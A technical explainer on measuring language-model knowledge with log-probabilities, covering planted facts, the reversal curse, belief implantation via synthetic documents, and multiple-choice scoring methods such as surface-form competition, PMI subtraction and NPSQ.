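Chang and colleagues measure the log-probability of the target after every training step. The relevant quantity is the change from the last measurement before the model saw the passage, because a model could assign "Deimos" a high log-probability without the passage (Mars has only two moons).

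The log-probability rose right after each encounter at all three distances, most for the exact wording and least for the sentences that combined facts. The rise took several steps because the training procedure carries part of each update over into the next ones. Chang and colleagues therefore defined the peak as the highest value within 50 steps. The log-probability then fell until the next encounter. Over ten encounters, it rose more than it fell.

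To measure the fading, they calculated how much of the gain was left some time after the last encounter. If ℓ is the log-probability of the target,

share retained = (ℓ later − ℓ before the first encounter) / (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first encounter)

The share of the peak gain retained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table gives the slopes for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 500 billion tokens. A slope of 0.25 means that a quarter of the peak gain disappeared between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000.

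| Test sentence | Identical copies: loss per tenfold increase in steps | Identical copies: gain gone after | Paraphrases: loss per tenfold increase in steps | Paraphrases: gain gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens | 0.21 | 235 billion tokens |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 95 billion tokens | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 210 billion tokens | 0.15 | 760 billion tokens |

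By these figures, about 35% of the gain on exact wording remained 1,000 steps after the last identical copy. The token counts are much less certain because they assume that the straight line continues beyond the measurements. At about 4 million tokens per step, 105 billion tokens is about 25,000 steps, and the measurements covered only about the first 1,500.

A test that marks answers right or wrong would have missed most of this. Suppose a target phrase has a log-probability of −12 before the model trains on the passage, −9 at the peak and −10.5 some time later. Its probability rises from 6 in a million to 123 in a million, then falls to 28 in a million. Even at the peak, the model would write the phrase only about once in 8,000 attempts, so it would fail the test all three times. The log-probabilities show that the phrase became 20 times as likely, then lost half of its gain in log-probability.

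The graded measure can also show whether a model learns faster from each example or has simply seen more examples. Accuracy mixes the two together, because either could explain why a model that has read more text generally answers more questions correctly. Chang and colleagues found that the gain per encounter did not increase between versions of the model that had read 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Repeating a text word for word gave larger gains than paraphrasing it at first, but those gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about equal.

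Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why models are poor at obscure facts. If the gain from one encounter vanishes before the next, the log-probability never builds up. This is plausible, but they did not test what the models wrote, so it is still a hypothesis that a rising log-probability leads to a correct answer. Their measure also doesn't show whether the model had linked "Zorgon" to the political reform in particular. The passage repeats the name many times, which could make "Zorgon" more probable in any text about a Martian government.

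### A baseline for knowing nothing

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, dealt with this last problem by calculating the score of a model that had learned the general pattern but nothing about any individual. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and a major. The name and the type of attribute always came before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", so the model could predict the value only by knowing the person. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the training text used 20 of them and the test used the other five, so the model could not succeed by remembering a particular sentence.

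There were 100 possible majors. A model that had learned the list but nothing about Zhu would do best by giving each major a probability of 0.01, which is a log-probability of −4.61. If the average log-probability of the correct major over many people is higher than this, the model must have learned something about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues calculated a baseline for all six attributes together in the same way.

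Learning went through three phases. In the very short first phase, the models learned which values were possible and reached the baseline. They then stayed there for a long time, with accuracy near zero, before starting to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau in log-probability, the models were developing the attention patterns that later let them look up a person's details (attention passes information from one position in the text to another). Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training new models that had to use an older model's attention patterns. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new models learned about individuals without a plateau. So even a graded measure can miss progress if the improving part of the network doesn't yet affect the output. The OLMo models had probably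 developed similar attention patterns long before Chang and colleagues planted anything, which would explain why the log-probabilities rose at once.

High confidence was poor evidence of knowledge. As soon as the models began to learn about the people in their training data, they also began to make confident but wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. These predictions were somewhat less confident than those about familiar people. Without a record of who was in the training data, a researcher who saw a high probability for "Statistics" after an unfamiliar name could easily have concluded that the model had learned this in training.

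### Testing a fact in reverse

In the most widely discussed result from planted facts, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023, *The Reversal Curse*) found no evidence that a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty of the facts put the name first, each in 30 wordings, and 30 others put the description first. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

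When the test prompt kept the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 produced the right description for 50.0% of the prompts and the right name for 96.7%. In the reverse order it scored 0.0% and 0.1%.

A model that scores zero may still have improved, so Berglund and colleagues also measured log-probabilities. For each fact the models had learned with the name first, the researchers put the description in ten new prompts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data. This cancels any general rise in the probability of the invented names, which comparing a model before and after training would not do. The researchers trained three copies of GPT-3 at each of four sizes, for 12 runs in total.

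| Size of GPT-3 | Correct name, mean of three runs | Random name, mean of three runs | Lowest p-value in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | 0.62 |

(The p-values are from t-tests. One run of the largest model had much lower values than the rest, about −19 for both names, which pulls down its averages.)

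No run showed a significant difference, though the correct name's mean was lower than the random name's in 11 of the 12 runs, by about 0.5 on average. This probably isn't evidence that training in one direction harms the other. The runs all used the same 30 facts, and some names are easier to predict than others whatever the prompt.

This null result is much stronger evidence than the score of zero. A log-probability around −10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so written answers would show no change even if the correct name had become ten times as likely. But with 30 pairs per run, the test could still miss a small effect. The test also measures only the model's output. Berglund and colleagues note that a model could have inferred the reverse statement and not produce it when prompted, since models learn to predict what people write. And the experiment used fine-tuning on a small set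 of facts, which may not work like pretraining, although a larger dataset and many other training settings gave the same result.

The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in what they had stored. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the network represents A so that it leads to B, without requiring B to lead to A.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of a list of celebrities, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Llama-1 base models, tested by the probability they gave the correct name, showed the same imbalance. As Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, this is weaker evidence than the planted facts, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how often each order appeared in the training text. For example, people describe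 Tom Cruise's mother as his mother far more often than they describe him as her son.

Later work has mostly confirmed the failure for ordinary training and narrowed down its cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% at getting from the description back to the name, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversals. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal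 Failures* (2026), models handle the concept of an inverse relation well enough, and training on both orders largely removes the problem.

Training that removes the reversal curse doesn't necessarily give the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several successful training methods and found that the reverse direction worked only if training had required the model to predict the missing name. The internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction. A low log-probability for a name after a description is therefore evidence about that direction only. The test also requires the reversed statement to be true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always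 give a true statement, so a model that doesn't reverse "Canberra is a city" has made no mistake. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each description to only one person.

### Belief in an invented company, read from two words

Some researchers plant a set of beliefs instead of single facts. They write many documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe an invented reality, and fine-tune a model on them. Most use a model that has already been post-trained, because repeating post-training for every new set of documents would be expensive. This fine-tuning can damage what the model knew before. Zucchet and colleagues' small models similarly lost much of their knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps of training on new ones.

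Nutter and colleagues tested a way around the problem, which they call grafting. They fine-tune the base model on the documents, work out how its weights changed, and add the same change to the post-trained model. To compare grafting with direct fine-tuning, they measured how far each model believed in Nexus Research, a company invented in the documents, and whether it had also started to believe in other things that don't exist. They tested the post-trained models in chat format, so the results are not direct evidence about the log-probabilities of base models.

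The measure asks whether something is real and starts the reply, as in "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". It then compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", each followed by a full stop. Each probability is normalized for length before the two are turned into shares that sum to one:

belief = P(real)^(1/m) / (P(real)^(1/m) + P(fictional)^(1/n))

where m and n are the numbers of tokens. The final score is an average over seven such sentence frames and several system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). Other frames use "imaginary", "invented" or "made up" as the opposite of "real".

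Nutter and colleagues started with 15 frames and kept the seven that best separated real things from invented ones in the unmodified models. All seven contain a question that names both possibilities or asks directly about existence. The bare statement "In truth, Tavoxidine is", with the completions "real" and "not real", didn't separate them at all. The researchers also dropped five entities that one of the models misjudged. This selection makes the unmodified models look better at telling real things from invented ones than they would with untested prompts, but it gives neither training method an obvious advantage.

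On Qwen3-14B, both methods planted the target belief, with average scores of 95% for direct fine-tuning and 98% for grafting, but direct fine-tuning had larger side effects. The unmodified model gave Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. This rose to 53% after direct fine-tuning and 18% after grafting. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55% after direct fine-tuning and 25% after grafting.

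These percentages may be unreliable because the candidate mass was often low. Its median was below 0.05 in four of the seven frames on Qwen3-14B and in five of the seven on Llama-3.3-70B. The models may still have been on topic, since a natural reply after "It is" might continue with "a fictional character" or "not a widely recognized entity", and neither begins with one of the two chosen words.

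Nutter and colleagues checked the scores by sampling. They took 125 of the entities, had the models write eight replies to each prompt, and asked another language model whether each reply treated the entity as real. The table shows the average belief, in percent, for well-known fictional things and for names the researchers made up. In each cell, the first figure comes from the log-probabilities and the second from the written replies.

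| Model | Training | Known fiction | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 6.5 → 0.9 | 5.7 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 28.6 → 8.1 | 22.8 → 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 52.8 → 30.3 | 60.1 → 58.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 8.4 → 1.7 | 21.2 → 11.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 13.7 → 2.0 | 27.5 → 5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | 44.8 → 17.6 | 71.3 → 65.0 |

The log-probabilities overstated belief in fictional things in every row. Nutter and colleagues report this without giving a cause, but length normalization probably explains part of it. Suppose "fictional" with its full stop has a probability of 0.01 and "real" with its full stop has 0.0001. The plain share of "real" is 1%. If each completion is two tokens long, normalization takes the square root of both probabilities, giving 0.1 and 0.01, and the share of "real" becomes 9%. Normalization pulls every score toward 50%.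 That would also explain why the unmodified Qwen3-14B scored real things at only 91.3%, although its written replies treated them as real 99.7% of the time.

A pull toward 50% can't be the whole explanation, since the directly trained Qwen3-14B scored 52.8% on known fiction, and such a pull would have lowered that score slightly. The low candidate mass may account for the rest. If a model usually describes Harry Potter as "a fictional character", the formula misses those replies and compares only the probability left on the candidates.

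The comparison between the two training methods still held because the distortions affected both. For a single prompt with completions of equal length, the normalization changes the size of a difference but not which model scores higher. In the written replies, direct fine-tuning still left the models more inclined to treat things that don't exist as real. On Llama-3.3-70B, the gap between the methods for known fiction was 31.1 points in the log-probabilities and 15.6 in the written replies, while the gap for made-up names was 43.8 and 59.7. Where a further round of training had almost erased the difference between the methods, both measures showed this.

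These direct comparisons are better evidence than the correlation of 0.974 mentioned earlier. That correlation covers both real and fictional things. Nearly all the real ones score above 85% and most of the fictional ones score far lower, so almost any sensible measure would produce a high correlation.

The written replies are also an imperfect standard, because many were too vague to judge. This was particularly true for made-up names on Llama-3.3-70B, where the judge could classify only 32% of the replies from the directly trained models and 71% from the grafted ones. Nutter and colleagues left the unclear replies out. Counting each as half a "real" answer would shrink the gap from 59.7 points to 24.6, though direct fine-tuning would still come out worse.

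A third measure, linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements, also showed that grafting preserved the distinction between real and made-up things better than direct fine-tuning did. But the three measures differed on what the damage was. In the probes' scores for Qwen3-14B, most of the damage from direct fine-tuning was a drop in belief in real things, from 76% to 60%. Belief in made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%. The log-probabilities showed nearly the reverse, with belief in real things unchanged.

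### Scoring whole replies

Comparing the probabilities of two fixed words can miss a model's answer if the model would phrase it differently. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored complete replies instead of single words. They tested whether a model trained on how a person reacts would also acquire the belief behind the reactions. The idea comes from cognitive therapy, which traces many everyday thoughts to a few core beliefs about oneself.

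Researchers trained six versions of each of ten instruction-tuned models, one for each of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The training data for each version was about 343 short first-person replies to ordinary events, such as a late bus, written from that belief but rarely naming it. The researchers then tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 other situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest log-probability per token as the model's choice.

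Before training, each belief accounted for 16.7% of the choices on average. Training raised the share of the belief behind the replies by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The test questions were unlike those in training, and asked, for example, why an event had happened or what the person would do next.

Whole replies suit the prompt better than isolated words because a person might say any of them at that point. But candidate mass no longer helps identify a bad prompt. Even if a model gave every token of a 15-token reply a probability of 0.3, the whole reply would have a probability of about 1 in 70 million, so six such replies together have almost no mass under any prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore needed other checks on whether the scores reflected the situation in the question.

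One check subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something," leaving only the part that depended on the situation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6.1, and the shift no longer distinguished the trained belief from others of the same kind, positive or negative. Most of the original shift came from replies expressing a certain belief becoming more probable regardless of the situation.

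Training may have made a certain style of sentence more likely without creating a belief, or it may have given the model a belief about itself that doesn't depend on the situation, which is how Wu and colleagues interpret the result. Subtracting the score after "Say something." can't distinguish these explanations, because a general belief would raise that score too. Other checks count against the simplest version of the first explanation. None of the test replies appeared in the training data, and there was still a 15-point shift on the one-third of questions where the matching reply had the smallest advantage in similarity to the training text. Training on emotionally neutral replies made the model choose "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often, but training on "worthy" replies had a larger effect.

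The choice of target also affected how specific the planted beliefs appeared to be. Wu and colleagues gave two of the models standard psychological scales and read the probability of each numerical rating. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the three pairs of opposite beliefs had its largest effect on the scale meant to measure it, and in Qwen3-8B only one did. With a different likelihood-based reading, two of the three pairs had their largest effect on the matching scale in both models.

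Wu and colleagues got their most striking result from factual questions that models trained on "incapable" replies and models trained on "capable" replies both answered correctly. When they added "I don't know" to the options, the "incapable" models gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. This is good evidence that more than style changed, since the training replies had almost nothing to do with factual questions and only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies contained the phrase "I don't know". Wu and colleagues describe the result as a change in behavior, but it too is based on probabilities over options supplied in advance. They did not test whether the models would say "I don't know" more often when writing their own answers.

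## Right answers that lose probability to synonyms

A researcher who scores written-out answers has to pick one wording for each, but the model may put most of its probability on a different wording of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues argued in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this made language models look worse at multiple-choice questions than they were. Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday questions. The question is "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle".

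A person who reads the four options picks the whirlpool bath. A base model prompted with only the question spreads its probability over every possible continuation. Much of it goes to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which aren't among the options, and very little goes to "Whirlpool bath", a rare phrase. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that all names for some kind of bath have a total probability of 0.50, including 0.004 for "Whirlpool bath", and all names for a puddle have a total of 0.015, including 0.010 for "Puddle". The model gives baths about 33 times as much probability as puddles, but it gets the question wrong because "Puddle" is 2.5 times as probable as "Whirlpool bath".

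The probability of a wording is a product:

P(wording | prompt) = P(idea | prompt) × the wording's share of that idea

Here "Whirlpool bath" gets a 0.008 share of its idea's probability, and "Puddle" gets 0.67. If the two shares were equal, however small, the wordings would rank in the same order as the ideas. Competition between wordings therefore changes a ranking only when it reduces one answer's probability much more than another's.

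Holtzman and colleagues give a second case, in which only the wording of the correct answer changes. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" first if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead.

### Subtracting the score after a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues proposed scoring each answer by how much the question raises its log-probability:

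score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Holtzman and colleagues call this domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. "Domain conditional" means that the neutral prompt still indicates what kind of text should follow. For CommonsenseQA the prompt is "the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". They found that probabilities varied wildly without such a prompt, since models rarely have to predict a fragment of text without any preceding text.

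With more invented numbers, the bath question works out like this:

| Option | P after the question | P after the neutral prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 5.99 |
| Puddle | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 3.00 |
| Cup | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Coffee cup | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | −0.69 |

The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 400 times as probable and "Puddle" only 20 times as probable, so the right answer now wins.

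The probability after the neutral prompt is also the idea's probability times the wording's share of it. If that share is the same after both prompts, it cancels, leaving log P(idea | question) − log P(idea | neutral prompt). The subtraction therefore removes the penalty for a rare wording, as intended, but it also removes any advantage an idea has from being a common answer, and sometimes that advantage should count.

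Suppose the right answer to a science question is "water", and its probability rises from 0.05 after the neutral prompt to 0.60 after the question. The probability of "mercury" rises from 0.0001 to 0.002. "Water" is now 300 times as probable as "mercury", but "mercury" gets the higher score because its probability grew 20-fold and that of "water" only 12-fold. Even if the model gave "water" a probability of 1 after the question, the two would only tie, because going from 0.05 to 1 is a 20-fold increase. Wiegreffe and colleagues object more generally that an answer right for many questions gets an artificially low score.

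Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on 16 sets of questions with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, without worked examples in the prompt. The method had the best or joint best accuracy on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows the percent accuracy of the largest GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 on ten of the sets. "Sum" picks the answer with the highest log-probability, "Mean" first divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, and "Subtraction" is the new score.

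| Questions | GPT-2: Sum | GPT-2: Mean | GPT-2: Subtraction | GPT-3: Sum | GPT-3: Mean | GPT-3: Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 22.4 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 38.6 | 38.5 | 47.8 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25.2 | 27.9 | 33.8 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 67.6 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
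| COPA (cause or effect) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| SST-2 (tone of a film review) | 84.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| TREC (type of question) | 22.8 | 24.0 | 32.8 | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 56.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (next event in a scene) | 38.4 | 48.9 | 37.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

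The gains on OpenBookQA are very large, and without some correction GPT-2 scores below the 25% expected from guessing. The losses at the bottom of the table show where the subtraction removes useful information. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are strange in any context. That strangeness is a good reason to reject them, but subtracting the log-probability after a neutral prompt cancels it. In ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock textbook phrases, and the subtraction cancels the advantage they get from being familiar. BoolQ's questions were mostly too hard for these models, and always answering "yes" would have scored 62.2%.

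Holtzman and colleagues tested whether the gains come from removing competition between wordings by reversing the COPA questions. Normally the model has to choose what follows "The bar closed because". The right answer, "it was 3 AM", has a log-probability of about −16, while the equally good "it was 3:30AM" has about −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the program scores "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so", and both values are about −12. Every option is now scored on the same string, so none can lose out because of its wording.

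This example is persuasive, but the overall results are less so. If competition were the main reason the ordinary score was low, reversing the questions should have raised it. Reversal raised it for four of the eight models, left one unchanged and lowered the other three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden a benefit. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that all the scoring methods give identical results on the reversed questions, but they have to, because the methods differ only in how they treat different targets.

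The subtraction is still in use on the kinds of question where it helped most. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides the log-probability by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and several others.

### How much competition can matter

A rise in accuracy after the subtraction doesn't show how much competition there was, because the subtraction changes other things too. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to measure competition directly, ideally by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. Nobody can list every wording, so they calculated an upper limit on the effect of competition instead.

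The other wordings can't have more probability than is left over after the listed answers, which is 1 minus the candidate mass. In the worst case, all of it belongs to the answer in second place. Competition therefore can't have changed the winner if

1 − candidate mass < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, which is still less than the probability of "whirlpool bath".

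When the condition fails, competition could have changed the winner, but it didn't necessarily do so. In the invented example about Australia's capital, Canberra had 0.30 and Sydney had 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is far more than Canberra's lead of 0.10. But Sydney would overtake Canberra only if other names for Sydney had a total probability of more than 0.10, which is implausible.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models (OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3, curie and davinci) and three models with further training. They used CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The table shows results for four of the models on CommonsenseQA with one worked example in the prompt. In every row, the program scored the full text of each answer. "Competition ruled out" is the percentage of questions that met the condition above.

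| Model | Options listed in the prompt? | Candidate mass | Competition ruled out | Accuracy, sum | Accuracy, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | No | 1.6% | 0% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| OPT 30B (base) | Yes | 75.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 20.2% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | No | 4.6% | 1.8% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | Yes | 85.6% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 29.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | No | 9.5% | 5.0% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
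| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | Yes | 99.0% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 74.0% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | No | 13.6% | 11.6% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | Yes | 93.0% | 92.8% | 79.8% | 76.8% |

Listing the options lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points for OPT and 12 for davinci, while the tuned models became more accurate. FLAN-T5's result is inflated because its training included CommonsenseQA. When the targets were letters instead of answer texts, OPT had a candidate mass of 97% but an accuracy of 18.4%, which is no better than guessing among five options.

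Listing the options also changes the task, so the base models' drop in accuracy doesn't show that competition from synonyms was harmless. The model now has to read a list and choose from it, which many base models do badly. For OPT, the list may have removed some errors that competition caused on the bare question but added more.

The pattern also varied between question sets. On OpenBookQA, listing the options raised davinci's accuracy from 33.0% to 41.7%, but applying the subtraction to the bare question raised it to 58.1%.

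Another comparison helps explain why candidate mass and accuracy do not always rise together. On MMLU, with no worked examples, listing the options raised the average candidate mass from 0% to 67%, even when the prompt left out the question. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by 12. The mass therefore depends mostly on whether the prompt includes the wording of the options, while the ranking of the options depends more on the question.

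Once the options are in the prompt, the subtraction usually lowers accuracy. The product formula partly explains this. After a list that includes "Whirlpool bath", a model that names a bath will probably copy that phrase, so the phrase's share of the idea's probability is close to 1. Its share after the neutral prompt is still 0.008. Subtracting therefore adds log(1/0.008), or 4.8, to the phrase's score to correct for a loss to synonyms that no longer occurs. This can't be the full explanation, because Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried listing the options in the neutral prompt and got worse results.

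They recommend leaving the options out and using the subtraction for base models, and listing the options without the subtraction for instruction-tuned ones. Later evidence suggests that whether this advice holds for base models may depend on their size. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. One of their criteria was how far the best model's score stood above chance, relative to the random variation in scores. On this criterion, the subtraction won 66% of its comparisons with other methods in the small models but only 17% in the larger ones. On another criterion, how steadily scores rose during training, it won only 18% even in the small models. Because they tested only three larger models, Qian and colleagues treat the differences between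 sizes as suggestive.

### Choices made without the question

Rare wording is one reason a model might prefer one answer over another regardless of the question. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how strong such preferences are in general. They calculate the top-scoring answer's lead over the runner-up with the question, then again with the question deleted. They attribute the lead without the question to the options, and the rest of the original lead to the question. If the options contribute more, they call the decision choice-sensitive.

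In the bath example, "Puddle" leads the right answer, "Whirlpool bath", by 0.92 in log-probability after the question. With the neutral prompt in place of the question, it leads by 3.91. The question therefore reduces the lead by 2.99, which is not enough to put the right answer ahead, and the decision is choice-sensitive.

Cho and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the models scored full answers without seeing the options. With the options in the prompt, the share was 20% to 40%. Neither dividing scores by length nor adding worked examples reduced it. They also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version had the lower share in all but one case.

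They describe choice-sensitive decisions as independent of the question, which overstates the result, because the question may also favor the winning answer, but less strongly than the options do. If the contributions of the options and the question varied equally and independently, half of all decisions would be choice-sensitive, so a figure of 50% to 60% means the two had roughly equal weight.

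Following the options can also lead to the right answer. When the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored full answers on MMLU without seeing a list of options, its choice-sensitive decisions were right 32% of the time and its other decisions 59%. When the prompt listed the options and the model scored their full text, the figures were 54% and 64%. A preference that comes from the options alone is therefore close to a guess in the first setting but much better than a guess in the second, where the model can compare the options. Using only the options need not be superficial, either. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, report that reasoning models given only the options sometimes work out the missing question.

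To isolate the effect of the question, Cho and colleagues propose the normalized probability shift by the question:

NPSQ = (log P(answer | question, options) − log P(answer | options)) / −log P(answer | options)

The numerator is the rise in log-probability that the question causes, much as in Holtzman and colleagues' score. (If the prompt doesn't list the options, that part is empty.) The denominator is the largest rise possible, since a log-probability can't go above zero. Dividing by it corrects for popular answers having less room to rise. "Water" rose by 2.48 out of a possible 3.00 and gets 0.83, while "mercury" rose by 3.00 out of a possible 9.21 and gets 0.33. "Whirlpool bath" still scores higher than "Puddle", 0.52 to 0.39.

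The NPSQ formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the answer's log-probability with the question to its log-probability without the question. NPSQ is therefore similar to length normalization. If every token were equally improbable without the question, an answer's log-probability without the question would be proportional to its number of tokens, and NPSQ would rank the answers exactly as the mean log-probability per token does.

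Cho and colleagues tested scoring methods by replacing one wrong option with "Hello, everyone." On HellaSwag, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave this option the highest summed log-probability in 93% of questions, and accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. With length normalization, a longer greeting scored highest in 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. With NPSQ, the model chose either greeting less than 0.2% of the time.

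The test shows how easily a fluent but irrelevant answer can get the highest raw log-probability. Cho and colleagues didn't compare NPSQ with the older subtraction, which also cancels a greeting's general fluency, so the test doesn't show that NPSQ is better. On the ordinary questions, NPSQ was more accurate than the standard scores when the prompt didn't list the options, and slightly less accurate when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found much the same pattern for the subtraction.

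### When a low candidate mass spoils a ranking

A ranking can survive a low candidate mass, as OPT's mostly did on CommonsenseQA, and the product formula shows when. For two answers a and b,

log odds of the wordings = log odds of the ideas + log(share of a / share of b)

The candidate mass doesn't appear in the formula. A difference between the two shares distorts the ranking, and that difference depends on how the candidates are worded. Kampala and Thimphu each have one usual name, so their shares should be similar even if the model puts most of its probability on other continuations. "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle" have very different shares.

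If the prompt changes but the targets don't, the last term is roughly constant and has little effect on comparisons between prompts. This may be why "True" and "False" separated right answers from wrong ones in Guo and colleagues' experiment despite their tiny candidate mass. A constant error shifts the point at which "True" overtakes "False" but doesn't change how the questions rank.

Neither the subtraction nor a list of synonyms helps when the missing probability belongs to a different task. The model that was about to answer a quoted question with "A", for example, wasn't using another wording for "30" or "50". In such cases, the prompt has to change.

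Researchers can test for competition between synonyms by rewording the answers. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of base models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so the training data for both contained the same facts. On ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter English model scored 5.3 percentage points higher than the Spanish one by summed log-probability. The subtraction reduced the gap only to 4.4 points and lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

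Janeiro and colleagues then had another language model write up to five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong, and scored each option by its most probable wording. In a setup with worked examples in each model's own language, this reduced the ARC-Easy gap from 2.3 points to 0.3. On MMLU, the gap between the 8-billion-parameter models fell from 3.4 points to 0.4.

Rewording only the right answers raised the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, but some gain is nearly guaranteed when the program keeps the best of several wordings. When every option was reworded in the same way, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. The original wordings had lowered the probability of wrong answers about as much as right ones, so competition from synonyms had little effect on the average score. It mattered more for individual questions and for comparing two models that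 had learned the same facts in different words.

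## Completing a sentence and answering a question about it

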